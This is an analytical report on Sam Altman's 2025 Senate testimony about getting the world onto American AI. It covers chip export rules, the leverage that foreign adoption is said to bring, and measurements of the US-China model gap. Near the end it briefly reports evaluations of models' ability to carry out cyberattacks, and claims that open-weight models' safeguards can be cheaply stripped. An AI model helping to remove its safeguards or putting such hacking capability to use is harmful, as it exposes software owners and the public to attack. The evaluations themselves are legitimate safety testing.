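# Sam Altman's 2025 Senate testimony on getting the world to use American AI

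## What Altman told the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the world should use American artificial intelligence, from chips to applications. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that Altman said more than 500 million people were using each week. Altman argued that worldwide use of American technology gives the United States influence over other countries. He also thought the American lead over China was hard to measure and not large.

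The hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired it, and Maria Cantwell of Washington was the ranking Democrat. It lasted a little more than three hours and 22 senators attended, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Before the hearing, Cruz said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, and that European-style regulation would only get in the way.

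Altman testified alongside three other executives. Lisa Su runs Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which designs processors, including specialised chips that run AI. Michael Intrator runs CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and had more than 250,000 AI chips in 32 data centres at the end of 2024. Brad Smith is the president of Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and software, including the AI assistant Copilot, which is built on OpenAI's models.

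All four companies sell what their executives were urging the world to buy, and they also sell to one another. CoreWeave alone had a contract worth nearly $12 billion to supply OpenAI. No foreign customers or sceptics of the export case testified. Altman did acknowledge his commercial interest. While stressing how much American products matter, he told Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri that he was "talking my book a little bit", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns.

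### The layers of the stack

Engineers use "stack" to mean a set of technologies in which each depends on the one below it. In his written testimony, Smith explains the idea using electricity. Thomas Edison lit a bulb in 1878, but lighting a city also took power plants, fuel, a grid, standard circuits and appliances.

Smith divides the AI stack into three layers. The bottom layer, infrastructure, consists of land, electricity, cooling, data centres and the chips inside them. The platform layer above it consists mainly of models, the trained systems that produce text, code or images, together with the data and software tools developers need to build on them. The top layer is applications, the products people use directly, such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

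Suppose a farmer in Kansas asks ChatGPT why the leaves on a soybean plant are turning yellow. The app on the phone, which belongs to the application layer, does very little of the computing. It sends a line or two of text over the internet to one of OpenAI's models, in the platform layer. The model runs in a data centre, perhaps one of CoreWeave's, where graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations at once, compute the answer. The data centre then sends a few paragraphs back to the phone. Altman described a similar process to Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, who was worried about places with poor broadband. Altman said people with weak connections can get the same quality of service because the heavy computing happens in the cloud.

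Training is building a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer someone. Both need data centres full of chips.

People in a country with no American chips, such as a farmer in Kenya, could still use an American application. A country can also run non-American models on American chips. CoreWeave's customers include Mistral, a French model developer. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had modified an openly released model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to remove harmful behaviour, but had banned its employees from using DeepSeek's app.

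The bottom layer is not wholly American either. AMD designs chips but owns no factories, so it depends on manufacturers such as the Taiwanese company TSMC. AMD had only recently become one of the first customers of TSMC's new plant in Arizona. So when the witnesses spoke of American technology, they mostly meant technology sold by American companies, wherever its parts were made.

### The rule on chip exports

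Export controls are government rules on which technology companies may supply abroad, to whom, and under what licence. In January 2025, in its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued a large new set of them for AI, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. ("Diffusion" here just means the spread of a technology among its users.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that handles export controls, wrote the rule. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule changed the existing controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The new control covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. The law firm Steptoe noted in *Trump administration charts new path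 on AI export controls* that the United States had never controlled the export of model weights, and that the rule would also have required a licence for certain advanced chips anywhere in the world.

How much a buyer could get depended on the buyer's country. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists three groups:

- The rule barred chip exports to countries it treated as adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
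- It capped exports to about 120 other countries.
- It exempted 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan and South Korea.

The caps were the main problem. Smith testified that the capped middle group, which he called "Tier Two," included Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. He argued that a government that regards AI as critical infrastructure will not rely on a supplier that may be forbidden to deliver. Cruz said the rule would have handed key markets to China. Opposition was bipartisan, since Cantwell had joined Cruz in urging the Biden administration not to adopt the rule.

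BIS's *Advanced compute resources* gives companies 120 days from publication to comply with most of the changes, which put the deadline at 15 May, a week after the hearing. But President Trump had already confirmed that he planned to rescind the rule, so the senators and witnesses were in effect discussing what should come next.

Near the end, Cruz put that question to each witness. He said that Nvidia, the chipmaker, wanted American chips everywhere, even in China, while others wanted to hold back at least the most advanced ones. None of the four witnesses asked for a market without controls. Smith would have allowed even the best GPUs to go abroad if a trusted company ran the data centre, met security standards and kept the Chinese military out. Altman accepted "some constraints" but wanted a policy of "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". He said OpenAI would keep its training,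 core research and biggest data centres in the United States and build inference centres with partner countries. He left the conditions for others to settle and did not say whether China could be a customer.

### The exchange with Senator Kim

Early in the hearing, Altman told Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana that other countries should be able to build with American technology, use American models and "be in our orbit". Later, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina raised the concern that programmers in poorer countries would build on free Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Altman promised that OpenAI would release an open model that summer, "because we want people to build on the U.S. stack".

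Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, went next and questioned Smith first. Smith had earlier told Cruz that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly would win the race, and that 78 percent of people live outside the United States and China. Kim asked what Congress could do about that, and Smith talked about the export caps.

Kim then asked Altman whether Smith had framed the race correctly. He asked whether it was about other nations building on the American stack, or about consumers and getting that 78 percent to use American applications. Kim suggested that the two might be connected.

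Altman chose the third option, calling them "heavily interrelated". He said the stack ran from chips at the bottom to applications at the top, and "we want the whole world on the U.S. stack". That meant both American chips and services like ChatGPT.

Kim asked whether building on American infrastructure more or less guarantees that a country's people will use American products. Altman replied that it probably made this "marginally more likely". That is a modest claim given the ambition of getting the world to use American AI, and it fits the Kenyan case above, where the app and the chips need not come from the same country.

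Altman then warned that a stack Americans do not trust might contain back doors, meaning hidden ways in, or corrupted data. He also predicted that companies would increasingly design the stack as a single system, from the chip to the consumer product, so that separating the layers would not work well. At the time of the hearing, companies could still separate them without much difficulty. Mistral was training models on CoreWeave's machines, and Microsoft had reworked a Chinese model for its own purposes. Altman gave these reasons before comparing AI with the iPhone and Google search and concluding that as much of the world as possible should adopt the entire American stack.

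### The wording

Altman said the sentence about the whole world during questioning. His prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), does not use the word "stack". It discusses "democratic AI", meaning AI built under American leadership on values such as freedom and transparency, and a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which would help foreign governments build data centres in return for investment in American ones.

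Altman said "U.S. stack" in his spoken testimony. The official record and Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), an independent transcript that Tech Policy Press published the next day, both have those words. US export policy later adopted the label "American AI stack", which is not a quotation from Altman. The label had already appeared in Intrator's written statement, in the section heading "Global Diffusion of the American AI Stack".

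The official transcript contains mistakes, so a second one is useful. In the official version, Cantwell ends her opening remarks by hoping that "our OpenAI standard wins the day", which would mean she wanted Altman's company to win. Her press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*, has "our open AI standard". The press release is right, because she had just contrasted an open architecture with a closed Chinese system.

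Elsewhere in the record, Altman praises "our latest models, like, 2003", where "2003" must be a mistranscription of o3, an OpenAI model released that spring. The room is also uncertain, because the record puts the hearing in the Russell building, but the committee's announcement had moved it to the Hart building. Lima-Strong's version has errors too (at one point Altman predicts "great ships" where he plainly said "chips") and includes a request that readers check the audio before quoting. But the two transcripts agree on the sentence about the stack.

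### Regulation, in 2023 and in 2025

Altman had asked the Senate for something different two years earlier. In May 2023 he told a Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful AI, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (2023). Goldman's *OpenAI's Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI* (2025) reports that he also proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those whose capabilities could pose significant risks.

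In 2025 Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe into a "heavy handed" system that requires government approval before developers release a model. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Goldman observed that the senators hardly challenged him on his change of position.

Altman did change his position, since a licence is a form of prior approval, but the one word makes the change look more complete than it was. His 2023 proposal was aimed particularly at dangerous models, while Cruz asked about AI in general. Altman also told Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that risk-based regulation made sense to him, and he asked for one light federal framework instead of fifty state ones.

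When Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough for now, Altman said no. He added that "some policy is good", but that he had grown more afraid of its going too far. Before asking, Schatz had said he did not think anyone, even on his own side of the committee, was proposing European-style preapproval. Altman had used his strongest word of the day against preapproval, which, if Schatz was right, nobody in the room was defending.

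Altman told Cruz that AI systems need computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that a country that falls short on any of the three cannot make the best models. If American rules held back American companies on one of them, he argued, users abroad would choose a better product from another country, and the United States would lose the influence that comes from supplying them.

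## How use abroad is supposed to give the United States influence

Altman twice compared AI to American technology that people abroad already use. When Cruz asked about European-style approval rules, Altman said, "The world uses iPhones and Google and Microsoft products, and that is wonderful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. He added, "that is how we have our influence". He put it more strongly to Kim, saying that "the leverage and the power the U.S. gets" from making the phone and the search engine that people most want "is huge". He thought American chips and other infrastructure were "no less important", though people talked about them less.

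Altman did not say whom the leverage works on or how the US government would use it. Leverage here means the influence one country gains over another by supplying something the other depends on. It is not obvious that the United States gains such influence when a Brazilian likes her iPhone. The witnesses gave several reasons why the use of American AI abroad helps the United States, but they tended not to distinguish between them.

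### From adoption to influence

Altman told Schmitt that other countries would make great chips and train great models, but would struggle to copy what a company gains when people use its product every day "for their hardest tasks". The company sees where the product fails and improves the next version, which attracts more users. Su described a similar cycle in which wider adoption brings in more developers, who improve the technology.

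Altman admitted in this answer to "talking my book a little bit", which fits, because the company that owns the product is the first to gain from a feedback loop. The United States gets a stronger industry, which is worth having, but no particular influence over the governments of the countries where the users live.

Smith relied on network effects, the tendency of a product to become more useful and harder to displace as more people use it. He told Cruz that the lesson of Huawei and 5G was that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant". Huawei is a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and 5G is the current generation of mobile networks.

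Smith's written testimony gives a longer account of Huawei, which doesn't quite support the lesson drawn from it. Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia were in the market first and defined the international standards. Huawei overtook them anyway, especially in developing countries, by investing in its products while the Chinese government subsidised sales. Huawei then kept its position mostly because users would lose money, time and function by switching to a rival. Cantwell had this in mind when she spoke of having to "tear out this system". Data centres are also hard to replace. Chatbots are different, because one person's answers don't improve when other people use the same app, except through the feedback that Altman described.

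Altman's warning about back doors gives the United States a good reason to avoid depending on China. Cantwell wanted a "tech NATO" of five democracies to warn other countries against using suppliers with government back doors. But the risk of back doors is a weaker reason for other countries to depend on the United States, because a government in Nairobi or Jakarta can have the same concern about American products.

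None of the four witnesses named the most direct kind of leverage, the power to stop supplying American AI. Smith came closest when he wrote that countries need confidence in "sustained and uninterrupted access" to it. Executives trying to sell abroad have little reason to dwell on this power, because a customer who thinks Washington might one day cut the supply will start looking for a second supplier. The threat therefore discourages the sales it depends on.

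Altman also conceded that American infrastructure makes people only "marginally more likely" to use American applications. If he is right, a country that buys American chips may still have few ChatGPT users, and each layer of the technology, from chips to applications, would have to produce influence on its own.

### Google, Huawei and the 2019 restrictions

The United States has already used its power to cut off supply in the smartphone market, so there is some evidence of how well it works. On 16 May 2019, according to Counterpoint Research (2020), the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, which names organisations that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence. Google complied with the restriction.

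Google could withdraw only part of what Huawei used. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) explains that the base of the Android operating system is open source, and that Amazon, for example, has used it to build a version without Google. Most commercial Android phones add Google Mobile Services, a proprietary package that includes Maps, Chrome and the Play Store, where people get their apps. New Huawei phones lost this package but could still run the open-source part of Android.

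This hardly mattered in China, because the authorities had already banned most Google apps, as PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%* points out. It did matter in other countries, where shoppers regarded apps such as Google Maps and Gmail as necessities, according to KrASIA's *Huawei's overseas retreat squeezes Chinese rivals*. This is probably the best evidence for Altman's claim. Even though China itself barely used Google, Washington could hurt a leading Chinese company because people in other countries relied on Google's apps.

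It is harder to say how much this hurt Huawei. Phones that Huawei had certified before the ban kept Google's services, which limited the damage in 2019, according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI is finally losing momentum in the smartphone market* (2020). The article also cites a report that Huawei expected its phone sales to drop by up to 20 percent in 2020, mainly because of the ban.

Huawei shipped 27 percent fewer phones outside mainland China in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, and 8 percent more inside it, according to Canalys' *Huawei trumps Samsung for first time in worldwide smartphone market* (2020). Together with the release's worldwide totals, those percentages imply that shipments abroad fell from about 22 million phones to about 16 million.

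Losing Google does not explain all of Huawei's decline abroad, because the pandemic was depressing sales nearly everywhere. Samsung, which kept Google's services and sells very few phones in China, shipped 30 percent fewer phones than a year before. On these figures, Huawei did no worse abroad than its main competitor, and it became the world's largest phone maker that quarter because it sold so many phones in China. NDTV attributed some of those strong sales in China to patriotic buying in response to the sanctions, but it also reported that losing Google had affected Huawei's business overseas.

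Then, in May 2020, the United States changed its export rules to stop foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, from using American technology to supply Huawei with advanced chips. It tightened the restrictions in August. In the third quarter, Huawei's shipments in China fell 18 percent from a year earlier, their first decline since 2014, Deng and Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

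Huawei's phone shipments fell by more than 81 percent in 2021, according to PhoneArena. That figure combines the effects of both restrictions and overstates them, because Huawei had spun off its budget brand Honor in 2020 (Euronews, 2021) and no longer counted Honor's phones as its own. The two effects are easier to separate in China, where Huawei's sales kept growing after it lost Google and shrank once it lost access to advanced chips. Chinese customers had substitutes for Google's apps, but Huawei had no good substitute for the chips.

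Huawei also built its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which it put on phones in 2021. In 2024 it released a version that no longer ran Android apps. Most HarmonyOS users are in China, so the system has not displaced Android elsewhere. But Huawei does not need Google at home, and the United States cannot make the same threat again with the same force. The restrictions weakened Huawei, at least for several years, but carrying out such a threat leaves the United States with much less influence over the company or country it targets.

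### The iPhone

The iPhone is less dominant than Altman's remark suggests. Apple has recently sold about one in five new smartphones worldwide, and *Data Security on Mobile Devices* puts Android's market share at 74.6 percent in May 2020. Altman was describing the phone people most want, though, rather than the one most people own. And because Google leads Android's development, American companies are the main developers of the operating systems on nearly all the world's phones.

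Apple also depends on China. Chinese factories have assembled most of the iPhones ever made, and Apple was the fourth-largest phone brand in the Chinese market in the second quarter of 2021, according to Euronews. Beijing could hurt Apple by slowing the factories or discouraging people there from buying its phones. An American president who wanted to use the iPhone as leverage against China would have to expect China to use it as leverage against the United States.

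### What a supplier can take back

A supplier's leverage depends on which layer of AI technology it provides, because layers differ in what the supplier can withdraw and how easily the customer can replace it.

Nvidia and AMD cannot take back chips they have sold. The buyer can run them for years, and the supplier can refuse only new chips, repairs and software updates. But chips become outdated quickly. Intrator said in his written statement that training performance rose fourfold between two recent generations of Nvidia chips, about two years apart. A country that lost its supply would keep its data centres, but they would fall behind everyone else's. Switching to another maker is expensive because engineers tune their software to particular chips, and there are few other makers.

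A cloud company can cut off a customer much more quickly because it runs the machines itself and can close the account at once. The customer then has to recover its data, rebuild its systems and find spare computing power elsewhere, which could take a large organisation months. The location of the data centre also matters, because a host government has some power over data centres on its territory. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries.

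A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, stays on computers that its developer controls. Altman told Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois that the US National Laboratories were the only partner to which OpenAI had given a copy of its model weights. Other customers would lose the model if OpenAI shut off their access. OpenAI already delays products in some countries. Altman told Schmitt about a company in-joke that each great new thing is "not available in the EU and a handful of other countries". He blamed European regulation, but OpenAI could use the same controls to obey an order from Washington.

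Customers can leave a hosted model fairly easily too, at least for casual use. Altman said that DeepSeek's app had briefly passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded AI tool. People will therefore try a rival, but they may not stay with it, and Altman saw no sign of DeepSeek becoming the default. Google search, one of his two examples of lasting American power, also looked less secure by the end of the hearing. Cruz said that Google's search traffic on Safari, Apple's browser, had just declined for the first time, and when he asked whether ChatGPT would replace Google, Altman thought it probably would not.

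People may find it harder to switch to a rival AI system the longer they use one. Altman told Moran that AI systems are most useful when they are highly personalised, and that they will get to know people over their lifetimes. A rival would start without that knowledge. Businesses that build a model into their daily work face a similar problem, because they have to test everything again when they change models.

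Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model without the developer's continued consent, so the developer can withhold only future versions. Altman acknowledged this when he discussed deepfakes with Klobuchar. He said there would be "a lot of these models floating around" and that he did not believe it would be possible to stop people from generating such content. The open model he had promised Budd could therefore make American technology more familiar abroad, but it would give Washington no way to cut off anyone's access. A developer in Kenya who has downloaded DeepSeek's model can likewise keep it whatever Beijing decides, although back doors and built-in propaganda remain a worry.

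A supplier can generally shut off a hosted model in an afternoon, but the customer can often find another one. Chips are much harder to replace, but the supplier cannot take them back after delivery.

### Whether to sell the chips at all

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the hearing had confused the means with the end. "But race to what? Market share," he wrote in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He thought the witnesses and senators cared about the sales of AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI when they should have cared about who has the computing power. He described their plan as winning the race by giving away America's advantage in it.

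In a follow-up post, *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi (2025) argues that the race that matters is the one to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that computing power is America's main advantage in it. He reasons that Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to buyers in the United States and allied countries, so selling chips elsewhere gains little and leaves America with fewer. He would rather have foreigners use American software than own American chips. He also expected the Gulf states to use any big data centres they hosted as leverage to extract concessions from Washington.

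Altman argued against separating the layers, but his phrase "marginally more likely" helps Zvi's case. If chips do little to bring in users for American applications, the United States could export ChatGPT and keep more of the chips.

Su gave the best reply in her written statement, arguing that partners who cannot get American platforms will adopt alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time". Technology improves partly through use, so a refused customer helps to improve a rival's product. HarmonyOS is a partial example, since Huawei built it under pressure and it succeeded mainly at home. Zvi answers that China wants far more AI chips than it can make, and so has few to export. Smith's testimony partly supports both arguments. He wrote that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to "scarce chips", which suggests that China is trying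 to win those markets but has little to sell them.

The importance of foreign adoption depends heavily on how suddenly AI advances. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if progress is gradual, AI will spread everywhere long before faster growth gives any country a decisive advantage. In that case, who adopts AI matters much more than who owns the chips. If progress is sudden, Zvi's case for keeping the chips is much stronger.

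Altman himself forecasts something closer to a leap in AI's abilities. His prepared statement says OpenAI is confident of reaching artificial general intelligence, which it loosely defines as human-level ability in many fields, while Trump is in office. He also told Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania that AI tools would start helping to create their successors, which some people call a "take off". Phones and search engines don't do this, so comparing AI with them leaves out the part of AI that Altman considers most important.

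### The buyers' side

Foreign governments have reasons to be wary of relying on American AI. Smith wrote that customers in the countries under the Biden administration's chip caps, including Poland and Greece, "now fear restricted access to American AI technology". Some American politicians are similarly wary of Chinese AI. In February 2025 Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada co-sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, and in the week of the hearing she introduced another to cover federal contractors.

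The European Union's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims, according to Intrator's written statement, to triple data centre capacity in the member states within five to seven years, with €20 billion for five "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Intrator presented the plan as competition for the United States. It would also make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies, which could not switch off a centre that Europeans ran. The centres would still need chips, though, and Su had told Cruz that America makes the best ones. American chip suppliers could therefore refuse Europe's new orders, but they could not cut it off overnight as a cloud company can.

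Buyers can also have influence. Europe gained it over American technology companies because they did not want to lose the European market. Smith told Senator Todd Young of Indiana that the United States had never adopted a national privacy law, while Europe had adopted two. He said most American companies of any size now follow European privacy rules even at home because running one system is more efficient.

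## How large the American lead over China is

Cruz asked the witnesses who was winning the AI race and, if it was America, how close China was. Altman, who answered first, said he believed American models, including those from OpenAI and Google, were "the best models in the world", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. He said it was "very hard to say how far ahead we are", but that he would say "not a huge amount of time". He thought keeping that lead would take infrastructure, sensible regulation and an entrepreneurial spirit. He said none of this was rocket science, as long as the country did not "make a silly mistake".

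He had sounded more confident in his opening remarks, when he said he was proud that America was leading in AI "so significantly". Altman did not reconcile the two statements, though a lead can be significant even if it lasts only a few months.

Fox Business' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quoted Altman accurately, but its headline described the US as "barely ahead of China". "Barely" is stronger than what Altman said, since "not a huge amount of time" could mean one month or eight. Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* omits only the word "very" from the quotation. A summary that keeps just "hard to say" leaves out his estimate that the lead was short.

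Senator Schmitt thought China was perhaps two to six months behind on large language models and a couple of years behind on chips. Senator Lummis said the American lead was shrinking to about six months. Neither gave a source, and Altman did not dispute their estimates. A month before the hearing, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had put the lead at about three months, rather than the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.

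Near the end of the hearing, Cruz asked how big a deal DeepSeek had been. "Not a huge deal," Altman said. He called the company's open model good and its researchers incredibly talented, and he expected more great models from them. He was more concerned about who would have the users, and thought it would have been bad if DeepSeek's app had replaced ChatGPT and other American apps as people's default. Su put DeepSeek's importance "somewhere in between" and thought its openness had mattered most.

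### Counting the gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To find the gap on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last day when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. That 14-month gap was the longest in Epoch's data, which begin in 2023. The shortest was four months, and the average was seven.

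Epoch published those figures in January 2026, when no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released on 16 April 2025. o3 scored about 147 on the index, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored about 145. By Epoch's method, the gap at the start of January was therefore about eight and a half months. Because the gap would grow daily until a better Chinese model came out, and could then fall by months overnight, the average is a better guide than the figure for any one day.

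The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range was about 140 to 153 for Qwen3-Max and about 144 to 149 for o3. With two more points, Qwen3-Max would have matched o3, and the gap would have been months shorter.

More recently, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points.

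Those two numbers are somewhat inconsistent. Epoch AI also estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out in September 2024. At that speed, eight points take about seven months, not four. The most likely explanation is that the leading models have improved faster than that trend in 2026. Zvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now." A gap can therefore shrink when measured in months while the difference in ability stays the same.

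### The choice of test

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not pick those that made DeepSeek look bad. It also kept one test private, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on its answers. The table compares DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the evaluation.

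| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

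Both models score close to full marks in competition mathematics, so only the harder tests have much room left to show a difference between them.

CAISI combines its results with a method that psychologists use for exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability, and every additional 200 points of ability triple its odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times out of ten.

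Some well-known estimates give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence had it falling from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June. By October it was around 3 percent, again the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. These must be different measures, because the record low of 6 percent came two months after Stanford's 2.7 percent. A three-point gap can also be small on one test and large on another, and none of these figures converts into months.

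### Copied and unreleased models

A developer can ask a rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has accused Moonshot AI and other Chinese laboratories of doing this with millions of exchanges, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Distillation makes the gap a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories could do alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They would rather know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A laboratory that learns largely from its rival's models may stay close behind but struggle to overtake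 it. The distinction matters less for Altman's argument about adoption, because a customer in Jakarta can use a distilled model just as well as an original one.

The published gap also uses release dates, but laboratories may have models much earlier. Epoch dates the first publication about o3 to 20 December 2024, almost four months before its release. Counting from December would add almost four months to the American lead over the Chinese models that followed. Chinese laboratories may hold models back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

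### Kimi K3 and after

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios declared the next day that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*.

Some evidence supported this. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), where people comparing models' work preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90. Both results appear in The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published,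 Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's (2026) count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities without the limits that developers place on customers.

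Zvi put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the best closed models overall, and most likely six. AISI's earlier study of hacking skills found a similar gap, with leading open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat larger on drawn-out attacks.

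In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Two House committee chairmen cite the comparison in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP. They conclude that Washington can no longer assume China is safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity.

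Five months is close to six and falls within AISI's range. The more important difference is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and, according to the chairmen, remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The gap may also widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. For now, the more careful estimates from 2026 mostly put the gap at four to eight months, so "not a huge amount of time" is still a fair description.

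### Chips

Nobody at the hearing challenged Schmitt's estimate that America led China in chips by a couple of years. Su thought American chips were the best, but she warned that a country can "get a lot done" without the best chips, and that China was catching up because there were many ways to do things.

A country also needs enough chips, and the difference here is easier to see in the number of calculations used to train each model. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later, and that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 33 times as many as Qwen3-Max. Epoch marks some of these estimates as speculative, but the errors would have to be very large to remove the difference.

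The extra computing has given American developers a lead of months. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by working more efficiently, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, and some through distillation and smuggled Nvidia chips. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, told a House committee that Chinese companies know they lack the chips to compete directly (Mahmood, 2026). At the same hearing, Chan (2026) said China is building its own full stack, from chips to applications.

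A shortage of chips also limits how many people a company can serve. A developer that publishes its model's weights avoids much of this problem, since its users supply the chips.

### Users

Altman thought a lead in products was harder to copy than one in chips or models, and OpenAI was well ahead in products. He cited ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users and its ranking by the analytics company Similarweb as the fifth-biggest website in the world. He told Kim ChatGPT was the most adopted AI service anywhere "by a quite significant margin".

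Developers who download models often choose Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen family has become the largest on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, with more than 100,000 versions adapted by other people. In November and December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on the site came from Chinese laboratories. Longform.social reported these figures from *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

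Downloads are a loose measure of use. Someone may download a model and never run it, or use a single copy to serve millions of customers. ChatGPT's users do not download a model, so they are not counted. Still, downloads show which models developers want to build on, and Budd worried at the hearing that developers would build on DeepSeek.

They also have few strong American models to choose from. In July 2026, the only open-weight models that scored above 50 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both Chinese, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Shockwave* (2026). The highest-scoring non-Chinese open-weight model, from Nvidia, scored 38.

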